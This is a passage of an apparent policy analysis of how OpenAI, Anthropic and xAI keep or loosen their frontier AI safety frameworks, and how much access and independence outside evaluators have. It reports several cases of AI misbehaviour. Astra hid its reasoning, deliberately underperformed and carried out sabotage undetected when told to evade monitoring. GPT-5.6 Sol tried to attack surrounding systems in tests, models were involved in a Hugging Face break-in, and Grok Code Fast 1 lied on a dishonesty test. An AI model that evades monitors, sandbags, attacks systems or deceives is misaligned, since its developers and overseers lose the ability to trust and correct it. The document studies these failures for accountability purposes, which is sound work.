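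The tests were only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra was not involved, as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-in. The evidence about Astra had at least one effect of its own, which was to make OpenAI monitor all of the model's work with tools, not just its training and tests. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. These measures were a real burden, but nobody can tell how many of them OpenAI would have taken on without the break-in.

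OpenAI's response also differed from the text of its policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. A full halt never began because on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out Critical ability, and when it confirmed the rating it also declared its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it still described that update as future work.

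Some critics thought the halt should have come earlier. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, quoted several who believed that the models in the Hugging Face break-in met the definition of Critical. OpenAI did not directly say whether they did, but later wrote that it had assessed one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A model can qualify as Critical by developing exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened systems, or by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the break-in but acknowledged that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. The second criterion doesn't mention severity, though people could still disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target.

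OpenAI released Astra despite one unwelcome result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI put more weight on evidence that Astra obeyed restrictions. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. This evidence is somewhat less reassuring because a model that can hide its reasoning is harder to test for obedience.

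Ordinary use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI first paused access, then used what it had learned to build new tests.

### Limits on a model below the threshold

Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users and sold everyone else the filtered Claude Fable 5, although it had tentatively placed the model below its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic plans to extend protections like those of ASL-3 to a wider range of uses when a model crosses that threshold. The filters on Fable 5 closely resemble this measure. Anthropic's doubts about the test results therefore affected the release,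 even though its formal conclusion did not require restrictions. This is evidence that the evaluations mattered, but Anthropic can withdraw voluntary restrictions more easily than safeguards it has promised.

None of these results led a company to cancel a release, but they did change the protections, who got access and, for Astra, the release date by a few weeks. Looking only at whether a model was released would miss these effects.

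### A rule read narrowly

On a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, the High cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex should also have triggered protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions. The framework lists this among the safeguards required at that threshold for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI did not claim to have met this requirement, and acknowledged in the model's system card that its internal monitoring worked only after the fact and was not adequate for the safeguards report that such a deployment would need.

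OpenAI argued that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it. The framework does include the words "in conjunction with" autonomy, but in the column on risks, where they describe how a model might escape OpenAI's controls. If the safeguard exists only to address that risk, a model without autonomy would not need it. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment, which gives OpenAI's reading some support.

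Another passage in the framework counts against OpenAI. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a company could use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a safeguards report, which its internal advisory group would have assessed, instead of using it as a reason not to write one. Well before the dispute began, an outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers such safeguards.

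OpenAI also handled uncertainty in two different ways in the same system card. It could not rule out High cybersecurity ability, so it treated the model as High. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but it treated the model as lacking that ability, based on substitute tests and expert judgment. The card contains evidence that might have prompted more caution. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours.

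OpenAI's documents support the substance of Gallagher's Midas Project account of the case, but they do not settle whether the company broke the law. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated California's SB 53, which makes published frameworks binding. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI was confident that it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording was not ambiguous and that the company could have changed it before the release. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

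The case looks like policy-practice decoupling unless OpenAI has a record from before the release showing that it always intended the narrower rule. The July break-in made the question more pressing because the models involved reportedly worked on their own for days. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. But the disputed safeguard might not have prevented the break-in, since a cybersecurity test is not obviously a large-scale internal deployment.

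### A numerical limit set aside

xAI's policy contained a much clearer rule. According to Gallagher, the version from August 2025 said that the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it does not believe when a prompt pressures it to. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%.

xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. This would be more convincing if the policy had contained an exception for coding models. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A dishonest coding model could also claim that its program had passed tests that it had never run.

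On Gallagher's account, this is the clearest case of policy-practice decoupling among the releases discussed here. xAI set the limit in advance and released the model even though its score was well over it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the 50% limit. Meeting that limit does not show that a model that lies 49% of the time is safe.

Outsiders could identify the breach only because xAI's policy set a numerical limit. The same release would have been much harder to criticize if the policy had promised "appropriate levels of honesty".

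### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic described its old Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, which implied that the company would pause if it could not provide them. The company openly removed this promise in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but this did not show that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections that future models would need. RAND, a research organization, had described security against the most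 capable states as "currently not possible".

The argument underlying these reasons was that if Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The new policy says that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Stronger security against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry.

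Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe, and it has not yet matched them. If even one competitor close behind Anthropic had not contained that risk, neither promise would apply. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause in other circumstances but did not commit it to doing so.

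The rewrite also removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, along with the duty to make a written case that the company had dealt with the risks. This threshold was the subject of the disputed staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. The remaining threshold for AI research is considerably higher.

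Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that the old promise put Anthropic's reputation at risk if it released a model without adequate protections, and that a Risk Report admitting the danger is too high would not have the same effect. They also object that Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work, and that it could have made further promises with little downside, such as requiring its board to approve the release of highly capable models.

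Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the policy more positively overall as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old version had allowed the company to lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. Many readers had taken the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Williams and Freund thought it was better to drop the promise openly than to leave it in place when the company would not follow it.

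### Whether dropping a promise is decoupling

Anthropic never reached a point at which its old policy required it to pause, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its promise to do so. If it would have, policy and practice were in line, and rewriting the policy removed a working constraint. Otherwise, the old policy was decoupled from practice, though nobody had yet been able to observe this, and the rewrite ended the decoupling. The rewrite is not itself policy-practice decoupling in either case, because the company now promises only what it expects to do.

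There is evidence that the old policy had some effect on what Anthropic did. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop the filters it used for Opus 4, and the different treatment of Sonnet 4 supports this. But Anthropic also acknowledged that ASL-3 was manageable, and it dropped the promise that could have been the most burdensome to keep.

Meyer and Rowan argue that an organization loses legitimacy when it admits that its structure does not fit its work, so they would have expected Anthropic's candour to hurt it. Some people did lose trust in the company. An organization interested only in appearances might have kept the promise and relied on the footnote.

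A company that is open about changing its policy can still comply with every version without being constrained by any of them, if it always changes a rule before the rule becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's history gives some grounds for this concern. In October 2024 it reported falling short of its first policy in four ways, and it considered the risk from each to be minimal. In three of the four cases, the remedy included changing or clarifying the policy. For example, after finishing one round of tests three days late, the company extended the permitted interval from three months to six. In the fourth case, staff had left out basic elicitation techniques, and the company began tracking such gaps.

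Not every change has loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. A fair test for means-ends decoupling would compare the date and direction of each change with the evaluation results Anthropic had at the time. If Anthropic repeatedly relaxed a rule just as a model approached the rule's limit, that would be evidence of decoupling, even if the company announced every change.

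### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without obvious legal consequences partly because it had written a separate document to comply with California's SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic had published the document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding protections attached to them.

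Anthropic's own documents confirm that it divides its promises in this way. Anthropic describes version 3.1 of its policy as voluntary and says that separate documents will cover legal requirements that go further than the policy or differ from it. It says that it wants the policy to focus on its most important measures, and that it uses "catastrophic risk" differently from the law. These are reasonable grounds for having two documents, but they do not explain why Anthropic should promise less in the legally binding one.

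OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It published a Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties and said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those duties (OpenAI, 2026). If regulators accept this division, a future breach of the Preparedness Framework may not break the law.

### Scoring the promises

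Individual cases can't show how strong the industry's promises are in general. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments.

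| Policy | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

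The bottom row shows the score a company could achieve by copying the best existing promise on each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, so companies could strengthen their policies considerably without inventing anything. The gap is largest in governance, where companies can borrow methods from older industries instead of waiting for better science.

These scores measure the text of the policies, not what companies do. xAI scored the same as Anthropic for analysing risks, although by Gallagher's account xAI set aside its limit on dishonesty within a week. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising to share its evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful practices but a vague policy would score badly.

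The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta scored 21% here, slightly more than Google DeepMind, while a broader assessment by AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write the policy of G42, the company that came third. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

Wang, Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards into 30 indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. For each of 16 companies, they looked for public evidence from the company itself, up to the end of 2024, and gave one point for each indicator the company satisfied. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, and Apple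 lowest at 13%.

A missing point does not prove that a company broke a promise, because Wang and colleagues scored undocumented practices as absent, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence of what they did. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies mostly do not develop their own models, and others may have withheld details to avoid helping thieves.

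## What outside evaluators can see, say and change

The researchers who scored companies' promises had only public documents to work from. Third-party evaluators sometimes see nonpublic material too, but the company decides how much they see, and a contract determines how much of it they can disclose.

### Model access, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things an evaluator needs from a company: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

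An evaluator with black-box access can question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. An evaluator with white-box access can examine all of the model's internal activity and train the model further.

Deeper access helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question about a pathogen once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 500 times has only a 39% chance of seeing that answer. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear.

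Information useful to outside evaluators includes the company's own test results, what it trained the model on and how its safeguards work. The time evaluators get with a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. They match these to the European Union's code of practice, which asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it concretely.

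| Level | Model access | Information | Matching standard in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A model with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

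On this reading, a company could give evaluators the lowest level of access and truthfully call it best practice. The last row is demanding because dangerous-capability evaluations are supposed to inform release decisions, so the highest level would suit any outside test that a company relies on. But Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get only black-box access.

Companies have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator could work out a model's size from the probabilities it outputs, carry know-how to a competitor, or misuse a version that has no safeguards. Company staff also have to supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

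Outside evaluators are also limited by which version of the model they see. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered subjects from laboratory planning to offensive hacking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release come too late for some dangers. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so nobody testing a finished model could have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a test of the model can't reveal those. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It was already moving into that work, which gives it an interest in the proposal, but its point about timing still holds.

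### A veto that nobody used

A contract can govern what an outside evaluator publishes. In spring 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report and agreed with its conclusion but not with its argument. The two organizations had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review. It redacted nothing and allowed publication.

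On 6 March, METR received the non-public material, which included an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. Anthropic therefore knew about the main criticisms six weeks before the public did. That gave it time to correct misunderstandings and to prepare changes to its own report.

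A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator who wants to publish has a reason to soften the text. There is no sign that METR did this, since its published review was highly critical of Anthropic's argument. A veto also makes a favorable review weaker evidence, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed an unfavorable one. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked it. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only.

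In the same months, METR ran a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This statement reveals no company secrets and lets readers judge how much they are missing.

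### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to evaluators working inside the company, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reported. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

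METR was already well into an assessment when Anthropic made the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Together they put in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

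METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its estimate from Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index was 1.9 times, but this fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

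Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

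METR also compared a safety claim in Anthropic's public August Risk Report with the fuller, private version that Anthropic gave METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

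The public statement was accurate if the central estimate was right. But Anthropic had earlier said that doubling the pace of AI progress would be one way to cross its threshold for automated research, and readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to a doubling. Greater doubt in private than in public is one of the signs of decoupling described earlier, and outsiders learned of it here because METR had read both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could publish this unwelcome conclusion even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review.

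### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Their work is mostly about alignment and how well the company would detect a misaligned model. None of them is assigned to check OpenAI's biology or cybersecurity rule-outs, so the programme provides little evidence about many of the claims in the company's system cards.

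Six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful actions) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

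The agreements give OpenAI different kinds of control over different assessors. It can also ask them to delay publication.

| Assessment | What the company can block | What it can redact or ask to redact | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's spring 2026 review of Anthropic | The whole review, during the pilot | Sensitive information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything |
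| METR's November 2026 reports on Anthropic | No general veto | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Information from talks with staff, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal to attest |
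| Transluce at OpenAI | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

The rule on talks with staff protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it could suppress some of the best evidence of decoupling. In Boiral's study of certified factories, a paper mill employee admitted that workers hid spills to avoid paperwork. Under a rule like Apollo's, Boiral could have published this only if the mill had formally confirmed it or he had other proof, which would be hard to find for a hidden spill. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

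Under its restriction on internal models, Transluce could not publish a finding that an unreleased model had behaved like those in the Hugging Face break-in. It could still report it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. Disagreements about access or redactions can also go to that committee. Transluce can therefore bypass the executives whose work it is assessing, but its final appeal is still to a part of OpenAI's own structure.

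Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, though he welcomed the programme and thought it plausibly met OpenAI's separate commitment under an accord with the White House.

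The pilot therefore falls short of Altman's promise, but only a lasting gap counts as decoupling, and it is too early to tell whether this one will last. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access. If the same restrictions are still in place at the end of 2027, the term "policy-practice decoupling" will fit much better.

### Whether access produces evidence

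Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises an objection in its title that applies to all these arrangements. An evaluator with access must still ask the right questions and publish enough for others to judge the answers. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's work at Anthropic, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

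METR's November assessment supports the objection in two ways. First, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together, so better access did not make up for immature science. Second, the redactions prevented outside researchers from trying their own interpretations. The public received an expert judgement, which is useful only as far as people trust the expert.

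One reason to trust METR is that it has published conclusions its hosts would not have chosen, including in both reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. If it had always agreed with the companies, readers would have much less reason to accept its conclusions when they can't see the evidence.

The evaluators do not claim that access is enough. Apollo considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce promises to list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight. If Transluce reports that OpenAI refused it the logs of a particular training run, readers will know that its conclusions do not cover that run, which they would not learn from an ordinary system card.

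### Friends, funding and permission

Critics also doubt that evaluators are independent enough to use their access well. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Part of the evidence comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

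*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives more specific cases of ties between outside evaluators and AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

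Both replies have some merit. Few people know how to bring out a model's full ability or read its training records, and most of the places to learn are AI companies. An evaluator with no ties to those companies might be easier to mislead. But expertise does not remove a conflict of interest, and working without payment removes only one kind of dependence.

Outside evaluators also depend on developers' permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including every report on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three, produced without company involvement, covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that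 let anyone download their models.

A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore decline the next pre-release evaluation, without needing to stop paying METR. METR could still test the model after release without the developer's involvement, as it says it occasionally does, but customers would already have the model and METR would lack the kind of private evidence that made its Anthropic reviews valuable. So an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if nobody there makes a threat.

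A forum post from someone at the advocacy group ControlAI, *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, goes further and argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. This can happen if people treat a model as safe until an evaluator proves otherwise, because the model then passes whether the evaluator finds nothing or runs out of time. But it depends on the rule that accompanies the test. With Claude Opus 4, an inconclusive result was enough to require stricter protections, so the burden stayed with Anthropic. In its spring review, METR also assessed whether Anthropic had proved its case, rather than trying to prove that the model was dangerous.

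### How often companies respond in public

Independence and access matter less if companies ignore what evaluators find. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper, who also worked on the access levels, and three colleagues looked for evidence of how companies had responded to findings. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

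They classed 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

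Casper and colleagues count a company as having responded to a finding only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed that measure to the finding. Suppose an evaluator reports in March that a model helps users evade DNA screening, and in May the company releases a version that refuses to help. If the release notes mention only "improved safeguards", they would count this as no response, even if the March report was the only reason for the change.

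The 86% therefore measures how often the public cannot trace a fix to a significant finding, not how often companies did nothing. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they responded to 57% of the significant findings. If they fixed nine in ten, they responded to 91%. The public record is consistent with either figure, and with no further fixes at all.

Timing could also make companies look less responsive than they are. The sample includes findings from as late as August 2026, three months before the study came out, and a company might need longer than that to retrain a model and describe the change. Companies could also look more responsive than they are, because the sample excludes any findings they persuaded evaluators not to publish, and a documented safeguard can count as a response even if it later turns out not to work.

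The study also misses some of what evaluators change. For example, METR expected Anthropic to correct its Risk Report. That correction would not change any model or safeguard, and it would not fit the study's examples of a response. It is still valuable for this subject because it brings the published account closer to the work behind it.

Companies may have reasons not to credit an evaluator. Saying exactly which weakness a fix addresses could help attackers, particularly if older versions of the model are still in use. Several people may have reported the same problem, or the company's own staff may have found it first. But these reasons do not easily explain silence in most of the 154 cases, because a company could acknowledge a report and confirm that it had acted without describing the weakness in detail.

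If a company fixes a problem but doesn't say so, the evaluator doesn't learn which tests were useful, customers can't tell whether an old warning still applies, and outsiders can't distinguish a careful company from one that files the reports away. The inspections that Meyer and Rowan called ceremonial would leave the same public record as inspections that led to unannounced repairs. To tell them apart, outsiders would need a retest by the original evaluator or access to the company's internal record of what it did about each finding.

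Governments usually did not press for an answer either. Casper and colleagues found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

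## Why companies, staff and lawmakers tolerate the gap

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewriting of its policy. When Anthropic published the new version in February 2026, he said the old one would have required the company to pause or slow down, whatever its competitors did, if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds for weapons or automated AI research. He thought such a declaration could badly damage the company while doing the public little good, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable call.

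Karnofsky had wanted the change for about a year, so the pressure he described also supported his case for it. His reassurance is harder to accept than his admission, because people under pressure can't easily judge how it affects them. Pressure can also weaken an assessment even when every decision is reasonable. For example, each of Anthropic's one-sided follow-ups to the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 may have been sensible on its own.

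### The price of an unwelcome conclusion

A simple calculation shows how the consequences of a finding can affect the finding. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *q* that its model is dangerous. Declaring the model dangerous costs the company *L*, and releasing a dangerous model without the declaration would cost it *D*. If the declaration would prevent that loss, a company that cares only about its own costs makes it when

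*q* > *L*/*D*.

Suppose *D* is $10 billion. If declaring means adding filters that cost $200 million, the company declares once *q* passes 2%. If it means a pause that costs $6 billion, the company waits until *q* passes 60%. The same test results could therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on what the policy requires next.

Anthropic's record roughly fits this pattern. It applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 on inconclusive evidence, when those protections were nearly ready. The higher thresholds implied protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar.

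Karnofsky also doubted that one company pausing alone would persuade anyone else to act. He described a grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomized trial. He expected a company that paused in this zone to appear to be raising a false alarm.

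Vague wording can relieve some of the pressure. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what its ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought that even technical employees with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he believed Anthropic probably met that version even without some of the measures it was building. When staff interpret a standard differently, a company can sincerely announce that it has met the standard even though some of them think it has not.

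Karnofsky's solution was to lower *L*. He expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in its Risk Reports if an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggered an unreasonable penalty. But an honest conclusion may then lead to less change. The company's August 2026 Risk Report gives mixed evidence on candour. Anthropic raised one risk estimate, but the public version was less open than the private one about how much AI was speeding up its research.

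### A model of proxy compliance

An AI company may also have little reason to make a product safer if nobody can verify the improvement. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this problem mathematically, with a vendor that sells an AI system, a customer that uses it, and a regulator that can punish the vendor if evidence of harm turns up.

The vendor first chooses its auditability *t*, meaning how easily others can check the system, and its mitigation *e*, the work that makes harm less likely. The customer sees both and decides how much monitoring *m* to do. Harm then occurs with probability *θ* − *e*, where *θ* is the risk without any mitigation. The probability that usable evidence emerges is

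*p* = 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*),

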